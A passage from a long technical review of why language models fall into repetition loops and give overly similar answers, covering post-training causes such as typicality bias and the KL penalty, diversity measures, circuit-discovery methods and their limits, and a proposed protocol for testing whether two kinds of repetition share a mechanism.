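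They also reject the description of the time metaphors as two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. In answers from 43 models that the original researchers shared with them, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The rest were scattered over many small groups. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious and refers to two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot.)

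The comparison still lacks human answers to the same prompts. The river is a very old metaphor for time, so people might also favour it heavily. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the crowdsourced answers. Parikh's human data help, but only for single words.

Rewording the prompt makes some difference. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the number of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled.

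### Stock names and phrases

Language models also reuse character names across stories. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. Under ordinary prompting, two characters drawn from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected if the model used only 14 names, all equally often.

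Banning the most common names made the answers concentrate on other names, many of them invented. Something similar happens in loops. After an edit, for example, the small Gemma model settled on a different constellation. But the similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because removing the top option from any concentrated distribution makes the next option the most likely.

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, found the same concentration in 1.1 million poems by 16 models. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits were specific to one model family: Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%, and Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". But each model rhymed thousands of different words somewhere in its output, so the models evidently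 could write more varied poems but seldom did.

According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced one such habit, a recurring story about a man named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### Annotators' preference for typical text

One proposed cause is human judgement. Developers often ask annotators to choose the better of two answers, then train the model towards the preferred kind. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Zhang and a separate group of colleagues, attributes mode collapse partly to typicality bias in these choices. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), the evidence is that annotators tended to prefer answers to which a base model (one with no post-training) already assigned a high probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct.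 Even a reward that predicted their choices perfectly would therefore favour conventional answers.

The 2025 paper is named after its remedy, a prompt called Verbalized Sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then drawing one joke according to those probabilities. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models leave blanks for the names, propose several sets of names with probabilities, and draw one set, which reduced name collisions by 89% on average. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the original Verbalized Sampling prompt did no better than a plain request for all the answers. When giving up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o scored 77.6% for coverage with Verbalized Sampling and 92.8% with the plain request.

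Much of the benefit may therefore come from putting the answers in one output, where the model can avoid repeating earlier ones, and less from the probabilities. But long lists risk list collapse. As with penalties on loops, the success of such a prompt doesn't show what caused the problem.

### Reward and the KL penalty

Typicality bias becomes stronger through the mathematics of reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For an answer y with reward r(y), the best possible policy is

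π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A's reward is higher by 0.1. The odds of A over B become 1.5 × e^(0.1/β):

| Penalty strength β | Optimal probability of A |
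|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% |

With a weak penalty, a slight preference becomes near certainty. If the rewards are equal, A stays at 60% whatever the penalty, so the penalty preserves any existing imbalance.

Typicality bias would raise A's probability further. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the reward includes a bonus of α × ln π_ref(y) for typical answers. The odds of A then become 1.5^(1 + α/β). If α is four times β, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and A's probability rises from 60% to 88%.

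*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer possible under the reference model keeps a probability above zero. That guarantee has little practical value, since if two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.05, the worse one ends up about 485 million times less likely. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by GX-Chen and others that common reward and penalty settings lead to optimal policies concentrated on one kind of answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The formula fits that view, because the probabilities concentrate as β shrinks.

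All of this describes the optimum, which real training may never reach, and it also depends on the reward. A reward for correctness alone scores two correct solutions equally, so it does not favor dropping either one.

### Where in training variety falls

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through its published training stages. Two versions went through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Other versions, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The researchers took 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between them. Changes are given in percentage points of the base model's variety.

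| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models, while the Instruct data came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to the data. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct version's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. The broader data evidently restored some of the variety that the narrower data had removed, and preference training then reduced it again.

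Other researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training removed it. Parikh found that, in three open training sequences, fine-tuning moved models furthest towards the stock one-word answers. If Karouzos and colleagues are right about the data, both results could hold for the models each study tested.

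The answers lost variety in meaning but not in wording. In creative writing, the Think version's score for variety of words rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the lost variety was no loss to users, because the base model's answers differed partly by being wrong in different ways. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the decline in variety remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 83.4% remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

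### Preferences already present in base models

Fine-tuning may bring out preferences that a model acquired in pretraining. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics tested later: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still developed a clear favourite for every topic except hope.

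They then added one metaphor per topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common one, the range was 1% to 12%. The model didn't pick up implausible food metaphors at all. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it wrote about a river in 48% of its answers.

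Fine-tuning can introduce a preference as well as amplify one, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify. In their own results, the sandwich took hold once the training set contained five to seven copies of it. Real fine-tuning data can repeat an idea far more often, as the 3,053 lighthouse stories show.

They also prompted base models directly. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, Llama's comparisons varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of the answers used a river. This is good evidence that a model can converge without post-training. It doesn't show that the preference comes from human writing, since a phrase typical of chatbots may lead a base model to imitate chatbot text in its pretraining data. The favourite comparison also depends on the context. In another test,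 replacing three well-known example metaphors with ones about nature moved the answers towards mist, seeds and fog.

### Models that vary too much

Whether a model's answers are too similar depends on how varied they should be. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of a target, such as a population of human answers. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much. Each draw is independent here, so the collision probability is the sum of the answers' squared probabilities.

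For example, a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% has a collision probability of 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58. If people split evenly, their collision probability is 0.50, so the ratio is 1.16 and the model is too uniform. If 90% of people say yes, their figure is 0.82, so the ratio is 0.71 and the same model is too varied.

Real models can be either less varied or more varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models against three large opinion surveys, and three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were less varied than people's. For programming problems, the ratios against human solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' programs were more varied than people's. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

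They also prove that the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that closely matches its training data must therefore have about the same variety as the data. So fine-tuning doesn't necessarily narrow a model, but it will if the examples are narrow, as they may be when two teacher models write all of them.

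### How sameness and loops respond to the same changes

Loops and sameness sometimes respond differently to training. Reinforcement learning on its own left most of Olmo 3's variety intact, while fine-tuning and preference training removed much of it. But preference training at the point where a loop begins nearly eliminated loops in a Qwen model, and fine-tuning Llama 2 on ordinary instructions made its output less repetitive. Training on long reasoning may worsen both problems. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety during this training, and a Qwen model trained in long reasoning fell into statement loops far more often than an ordinary one. However, these results come from different models, and the preference data had different aims.

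Larger models usually loop less, but they don't reliably give more varied answers. Parikh scored models by how rare their answers were among other models' answers. Small open models averaged 2.33 bits, compared with 1.54 for models from the leading American laboratories, so a typical answer from a small model was about 1.7 times rarer. He also cites a benchmark in which larger models were often less varied than smaller ones of the same family. But small models often receive lighter post-training, which could explain part of the gap. And in the poetry study, the two smallest Qwen3 models had the most overlap in vocabulary of all the models.

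Lower temperatures encourage both loops and sameness across answers. Under greedy decoding, repeated runs of one prompt should give the same answer. Raising the temperature reduces loops much more than it reduces sameness. At a temperature of 1, statement loops in a DeepSeek model became rare, whereas the answers in *Artificial Hivemind* were still highly similar.

Arithmetic may explain part of this difference. A loop continues only if the model picks the repeated token every time, which is unlikely over a long phrase unless each token is nearly certain. For separate answers to be similar, the model needs to pick its most likely idea only once per answer, so an idea with a probability of 0.9 will appear in about 90 of 100 answers.

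Turning reasoning on or off also affects looping and sameness across answers differently. In the Gemma 4 tests, the 31B model looped only with reasoning on, and the smallest model looped only with it off. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed Olmo 3's written reasoning, its answers became less accurate but hardly more varied. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that reasoning didn't change which names a model favoured.

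The copying account of loops can't directly explain sameness across separate answers. A new conversation doesn't contain the model's earlier answers, so induction heads can't copy them and repetition can't reinforce itself from one answer to the next. The two behaviours could still share components. For instance, a neuron in a late layer that strengthens whichever token is already most likely would help a loop continue, and would also make the model more likely to give the same answer in each new conversation.

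Karouzos and colleagues, Fortier and colleagues, and Parikh all compared outputs. They didn't switch off heads or neurons to see whether loops and sameness changed together, so their results can neither establish nor rule out shared components. Different training causes don't rule them out either, because those causes could act on the same neuron.

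## Tests for a shared mechanism

Most experiments so far changed part of a model and recorded the effect on one kind of output. To show that two kinds share a mechanism, researchers would have to find the parts responsible for each and test whether those parts also affect the other. They usually look for those parts with circuit discovery, where a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections thought to implement a behaviour.

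### How circuit discovery works

Researchers first treat the model as a graph. Each attention head and each MLP layer is a node, and an edge runs from a node to every later node that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in this form, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about a million. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual search, which takes five steps:

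1. Choose a task and collect prompts for it. In a common one, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary".
2. Pair each prompt with a counterfactual that removes the clue, for example by replacing the second "John" with another name.
3. Score every edge on every prompt by estimating how much the output would change if the edge carried its value from the counterfactual run.
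4. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
5. Keep the edges with the highest averages, give all the others their counterfactual values, and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

The result of the last step is the circuit's faithfulness. Write m for the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every edge replaced. Then

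faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with every edge replaced and 4.2 for the circuit, faithfulness is (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8, a common target. Faithfulness is above 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and below 0 if the circuit favours it less strongly than the model with every edge replaced.

### Why a faithful circuit can contain several mechanisms

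The averaging in step 4 hides differences between prompts. Suppose half the prompts depend on edge a and half on edge b. Edge a scores 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, and edge b does the reverse. Both average 0.5, the same as an edge that scores 0.5 on every prompt. The search keeps all three edges and returns them as one circuit, because it can't return more than one. Finding a single circuit for "repetition" therefore wouldn't show that repetition has a single mechanism.

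Rai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other, entity binding, gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what one of the boxes contains. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 5% of the model's edges, and measured faithfulness on both tasks:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
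|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit failed on the other task, but the mixed circuit did well on both. The search had mostly joined the two circuits together, so the mixed circuit's success does not show that the model adds numbers and tracks boxes in the same way. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% were shared with the addition circuit only, 55% with the entity-binding circuit only, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

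The same scoring method gave similar results for all ten combinations of model and task pair, and a cruder method did for seven of nine. The cruder method's mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it mainly captured addition. A mixture can therefore produce a faithful circuit, but doesn't always.

The two tasks' circuits share many edges, yet neither circuit can do the other's task. Similarly, Mahaut and Franzon found attention heads that are active in both natural and copied loops, but this overlap doesn't by itself show that the two kinds of loop share a mechanism.

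### Transfer between versions of the same task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether prompts for a single task all use the same circuit. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the type of name. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on another version of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the second version's own circuit by more than the noise floor, an estimate of how much faithfulness varies with the choice of test prompts.

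| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The last task is the closest to a verbatim loop, because the model has to copy what followed the same words earlier. It was the only task in which every pair transferred both ways in all three models. This is modest evidence that copying works the same way whether the model must match two, three or four earlier words. But the researchers supplied the repeated sequences, so the result provides little evidence about how loops start.

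One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-box circuit. The eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two partly overlap. The search may also have found a better circuit for one version than for the other.

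They treat the seven pairs whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. But in three of the seven, one of the circuits counted as failing still scored at least 0.91. The eighth-box circuit scored 0.96 on third-box questions and counted as a failure because the third-box circuit scored 1.08 on them, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's behaviour. The clearest cases are those that replace people's names with labels such as "Person X". In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for labels. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the circuit for names.

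### How much overlap to expect

Edge overlap seems like a more direct test. Researchers usually calculate it by dividing the number of edges the two circuits share by the total number of distinct edges across both. If two circuits have 1,000 edges each and share 600, the overlap is 600/1,400, or 0.43.

This number means little without a baseline. Two random sets that each contain 5% of a model's edges would have an overlap of about 0.026, because they would share 0.25% of all edges and cover 9.75% between them. Even for the same task, circuits that Rai and colleagues found from separate halves of the prompts for one version had an overlap of only 0.58. The seven pairs that didn't transfer in either direction had overlaps from 0.30 to 0.48, far above chance and not very far below the overlap for identical tasks. Median overlap was also nearly the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55)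 and pairs that transferred both ways (0.54).

The 0.58 also shows a weakness in the transfer test. The search finds a noticeably different circuit when run on different prompts of the same kind, but the noise floor allows only for variation in the test prompts. A better baseline would be the loss in faithfulness when a circuit found on one half of the prompts is tested on the other half.

### Grouping examples before the search

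Rai and colleagues try to avoid merging mechanisms by clustering the prompts before the averaging. For each prompt, they list the edges that account for 99% of the total attribution score. They then compress each list to 20 numbers, group prompts with similar lists, and search for a circuit in each group.

This clustering worked well when the data came from different tasks. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, it produced seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. Each cluster's circuit was faithful to prompts from its own task and nearly useless on almost all the others. Random groups of prompts produced circuits that covered both tasks.

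Results within a single task were less clear. In all seven pairs that had failed both ways, the method mostly put the two versions in different clusters. But only four of the seven then produced circuits that clearly covered different versions, compared with two of seven for random groups. For the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

Rai and colleagues are right to call the clusters hypotheses, because the software returns as many clusters as its settings require. Seven clusters for two tasks don't imply seven mechanisms, and within a task the researchers set the number of clusters to the number of versions they had written. Prompts can also have similar scores because of their format. If researchers clustered looping outputs this way, they might separate short cycles from long ones even if the same heads produced both. Each proposed group therefore needs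 a transfer test and an intervention.

### Evidence for a mechanism shared across prompts

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to show that a mechanism is shared. The researchers compared two ways of asking for the same thing, an instruction such as "The capital city of Japan is" and a prompt with examples such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Models can do much better with one than with the other, which could mean that they handle the two differently.

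The researchers converted each attention head's output into the words it most favoured, and for some heads these words described the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 favoured "cities" when the task was to name a capital, whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these task heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. The definition of a task head was loose, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words was on a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts.

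Overlap alone couldn't settle the question, so the researchers tested whether the heads carried the same information. They recorded the heads' average output on one kind of prompt, strengthened it, and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't state a task. Outputs recorded from instructions improved accuracy about as much as outputs recorded from examples. As a control, they inserted outputs from a related task, naming the country's currency, into the same heads. Accuracy didn't improve as it had before, so the benefit came from information about the particular task.

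Yang and colleagues also used the heads to explain failures. The heads were more active on prompts that the model answered correctly, and strengthening them corrected some of its wrong answers. As they became stronger, more of the later heads that retrieve facts favoured the correct answer. The heads for naming a product's maker were less active after ambiguous examples such as "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", where the model could also take the task to be naming the product's country.

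The sharing was only partial. Activating the heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Earlier work had also found another set of heads that represent tasks, and these are mostly different for instructions and examples. The same behaviour can therefore depend on both shared and separate parts.

When the researchers strengthened heads that represent the Python programming language, the model switched from writing JavaScript to writing Python. When they strengthened the heads further, it just repeated "Python". This is a warning for studies of loops, because a component can evidently cause repetition when researchers strengthen it enough, even if its normal role has nothing to do with loops.

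### A protocol for two kinds of repetition

Researchers could combine these methods to compare verbatim loops with list collapses. They would need a model that produces both, as the largest Gemma 4 model did.

Researchers should collect loops that the model fell into by itself and compare them at the same stage, such as just before the second copy starts. They should repeat the analysis after several copies, because one part of the model may start a loop and another may sustain it. The measure m could be the score of the token that continues the repetition minus the score of the highest-scoring token that would end it. For the counterfactual, they could replace the earlier copies with different sentences or list entries of the same length, so that the model has nothing to repeat.

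Researchers should find a circuit for each kind of repetitive or rigid output. They should do this twice, using separate halves of the examples, to learn how much faithfulness a circuit loses when it is applied to different examples of the same kind.

**Test each circuit on the other kind.** The numbers in this table are invented:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on verbatim loops | Faithfulness on list collapses |
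|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loops | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| List collapses | 0.50 | 0.85 |

In this example, each circuit scores 0.40 lower on the other kind of repetition than the circuit made for that kind. If a circuit found on half the examples of one kind scores only about 0.05 lower on the other half, then neither circuit is sufficient for the other kind of repetition.

That still wouldn't show that the mechanisms are separate. A list collapse might need one part that detects a repeated entry despite its new number, and another that copies the entry. The circuit for verbatim loops could contain the copying part but not the detecting part. It would then score badly on lists even though the two kinds of repetition share an important part.

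**Remove the shared and separate parts.** Researchers could divide the edges into those found in both circuits, those found only for verbatim loops and those found only for list collapses. They would remove each set from the full model and let it write whole outputs. Suppose they start with 100 outputs of each kind, all of which loop under greedy decoding. These numbers are also invented:

| Edges removed | Verbatim loops remaining | List collapses remaining |
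|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Shared | 25 | 30 |
| Verbatim loops only | 50 | 88 |
| List collapses only | 91 | 45 |
| Random, average of 19 sets | 88 | 90 |

The random sets should match the tested set in size, type of connection and layer. This comparison is needed because random edits also removed some loops in the Gemma 4 study. With 19 random sets, removing a tested set no better than random would reduce repetition more than removing any of them only one time in 20. In the example, removing the shared edges greatly reduces both kinds of repetition, while removing either separate set reduces only its own kind more than removing the random sets does.

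As in the Gemma 4 tests, researchers should also count finished outputs and check performance on ordinary tasks.

Following Yang and colleagues, researchers could record the shared part's average output during verbatim loops and insert it while the model writes a list that hasn't yet collapsed. If the list then collapses more often, the shared part probably carries similar information in both cases. As a control, researchers could insert output recorded while the model copies a quotation on request. If that caused collapse just as often, the two kinds of repetition would share the model's general copying process, which many useful outputs also need.

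Researchers should repeat the tests on a set of new prompts, keeping the circuits fixed. They would have to run the whole search again in another model, because the second model's edges don't correspond to those of the first.

### What the possible results would mean

| Transfer between kinds | Removing the shared part | Removing the separate parts | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works both ways | Reduces both kinds | Has little effect | One circuit at this level of detail |
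| Fails both ways | Reduces both kinds | Each reduces its own kind | Separate parts that work with a common one |
| Fails both ways | No better than random | Each reduces its own kind | Two circuits with unimportant overlap |
| Works one way | Reduces both kinds | Only one matters, for its own kind | One kind needs what the other needs, and something more |
| Any result | No better than random | No better than random | The search missed the cause, or other parts took over |

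The first row would still not rule out the problem that Rai and colleagues identified. A circuit for verbatim loops could, for example, combine one part for short cycles with another for long ones. If list collapses also came in these two types, both circuits would contain both parts and transfer perfectly. Researchers should therefore check transfer within each kind before comparing the two.

The protocol would be harder to apply to rigidity and sameness across answers. Circuit discovery needs a choice between particular tokens, but a model may abandon an instruction gradually over several paragraphs. Sameness sometimes involves only one token, such as "oak" when the user asks for a tree. Researchers would have to compare "oak" with other trees to learn why the model names it so often, because a circuit that favours "oak" over "copper" would mostly show how the model knows that an oak is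 a tree.

A loop also extends over hundreds of tokens, while a circuit normally explains a single token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that circuits aren't the only way to describe a mechanism. In the 1990s, for example, researchers described recurrent networks as finite-state automata, which move between a limited number of states as they read each word. A similar description of loops might have one state for normal writing, another for early repetition and a third for an established loop. Two kinds of repetition could then start in different states and end in the same one.

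### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a well-run search may find only one of several circuits that work. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the output perfectly. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways.

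Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like their intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the test perfectly, with a combined 159 different matches. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. There were fewer explanations when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, so the problem may be less severe in a language model, which has a great deal to learn. They acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models.

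Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They looked for a circuit for the task with Mary and John, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt.

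Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that several circuits can each do the task alone. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 edges the two circuits share are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. Either way, a circuit's success in isolation does not reliably show what it does in the full model.

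Low overlap between a circuit for verbatim loops and one for list collapses might therefore be an accident of the search. Repeating the search on each behaviour would show how much circuits for the same behaviour vary. Researchers could also reward the search for reusing edges instead of penalising reuse. If one circuit then explained both behaviours with no more edges than either needs alone, there would be little reason to propose two. The size limit is essential because a larger circuit could simply contain two separate ones.

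Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. If the aim is to prevent loops, any circuit that predicts the effect of an intervention could be good enough. But researchers can't tell whether there is one mechanism or several while equally good explanations contain different numbers of them.

### Components that take over after an ablation

An ablation can miss a cause if backup components take over from the ones removed. Chen and colleagues describe an example that Kevin Wang and others found in GPT-2 in 2022. Certain heads copy the correct name in the task with Mary and John. When Wang's team removed them, other, largely inactive heads began copying the name. Researchers later found similar compensation between whole layers and called it the hydra effect.

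Suppose a repeated token has log-odds of 4, of which one attention head contributes 3, and a backup component adds 2.5 when that head is removed. Removing the head then lowers the token's probability only from 98.2% to 97.1%, so the head appears unimportant. Without the backup, the probability would fall to 73%.

Backup heads could also make a shared part look specific to one kind of repetition. If they took over during list collapses but not during verbatim loops, removing the shared part would reduce only the verbatim loops. To guard against this, researchers could record which components become more active after the ablation and remove those too. They could also activate the shared part in text that isn't yet repetitive, because this doesn't trigger the compensation that follows a removal.

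### Whether a result carries over to other models

When researchers repeat the protocol in a second model, they have to decide what would count as finding the same mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways parts of different models can correspond. The parts may perform the same function, occupy similar positions, develop at the same point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights or patterns of activity.

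Trott tested two of these in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained nine times from different random starting points. He looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token, which make induction possible. They appeared at nearly the same stage of training in every model, after about 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied much more. He measured where the heads attended and didn't intervene on them, so he leaves open whether they all perform the same function.

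Researchers comparing loops across two models should therefore test whether the parts do the same job, connect in the same way, and have the same pattern of effects when removed. The head numbers, and even the layers, may not match. If verbatim loops and list collapses shared a copying stage in one model but not in another, both results could be correct, and whether there is one mechanism or several would depend on the model.

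## How behavioural categories should relate to internal structure

Even if experiments showed that verbatim loops and list collapses depend on partly different circuits, researchers would still have to decide whether to treat them as two problems or as two forms of one. Neuroscientists and philosophers have long argued over such decisions, mostly about memory and disease.

### The argument for splitting

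The standard example is a patient known as H. M. To relieve his severe epilepsy, surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could still learn new skills, but he could no longer retain new facts or events. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, sets out the reasoning that many researchers have built on such cases:

1. Damage can disrupt memory for facts or memory for skills without disrupting the other.
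2. If so, different mechanisms produce the two.
3. A single natural kind has one mechanism in each instance.
4. Memory for facts and memory for skills are therefore different kinds of memory.

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is organised, so what researchers learn from some of its members tends to hold for the others.

The second step isn't certain. Craver cites work by David Plaut, who argued that damage can disrupt two categories of memory independently even when one neural network handles both. The third step has exceptions too. A surgeon can remove one kidney and leave the other working, but that doesn't show that the body has two kinds of filtering. Craver thinks a split is justified only if the two things also differ in their circumstances or history, such as what triggers them or how they developed.

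Two attention heads that copy the same phrase do the same job, so finding both is no reason to divide loops into two kinds. There is a better case for separating statement loops from numerical loops, because they have different triggers. But if one process sustains both, the difference in triggers justifies separate categories only for how the loops start.

### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

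Many philosophers hold that a natural kind is a set of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. On this view, psychiatrists should split the diagnosis of schizophrenia if two mechanisms turned out to produce it, and merge major and minor depression if one mechanism produced both. Researchers could then settle disputes about categories by discovering mechanisms.

*Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver, 2009) replies that mechanisms can't settle such disputes alone, because people's purposes partly determine which mechanism defines a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one ends and another begins. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) identifies three difficulties in Craver's argument, all of which arise for loops.

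People may draw the boundary of a mechanism in different places, depending on what they want to change. An engineer choosing sampling settings would count the sampling rule as part of the mechanism that sustains a loop, while one editing the model's weights would treat it as a fixed condition.

Whether two components share a mechanism also depends on how much detail the description includes. Two attention heads in different layers have the same mechanism if the description is "copies the token that followed the current one last time", but different mechanisms if it includes their weights.

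Third, causes and outcomes don't match one to one. In medicine, different causes can lead to the same disease process, and one cause can lead to different processes in different circumstances, as in late-stage syphilis. Similarly, a model can get stuck in a loop after either a failed proof or a run of repeating digits, and a model that runs out of correct answers may invent an answer, repeat one or keep correcting itself.

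This doesn't make the categories arbitrary, because once an engineer has said what she wants to predict or repair, experiments can show which grouping helps her do that better. Onishi and Serpico conclude that human interests will remain part of any satisfactory account of natural kinds, even one that replaces mechanisms with looser networks of causes.

### Two circuits that copy what came next

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

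In the earlier example "red fox ran. red", where the full stop is also a token, two circuits could both copy what came next:

| Level | Matching circuit | Counting circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Promote the token that came next last time | The same |
| Algorithmic | Find the earlier "red" and copy the token after it | Copy the token three positions back |
| Implementation | An induction head and an earlier head | Other heads that track position |

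Both circuits promote "fox", and they will promote the same token at every step if the phrase keeps repeating exactly. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different mechanisms can perform the same function. The matching circuit works like the induction heads described earlier, while the counting circuit is hypothetical.

Adding one word shows the difference between the matching and counting circuits. In "red fox ran. old red", the matching circuit still promotes "fox", but the token three positions back, which the counting circuit relies on, is now "ran". A remedy that inserted a stray word would therefore disrupt the counting circuit and leave the matching circuit working. This difference matters when deciding whether to use that remedy, even though loops can be detected without knowing which circuit caused them.

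The same problem affects comparisons between language models and people. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that a model can solve a task as well as people do but use different representations and steps. They recommend following up a behavioural match by intervening on the model.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

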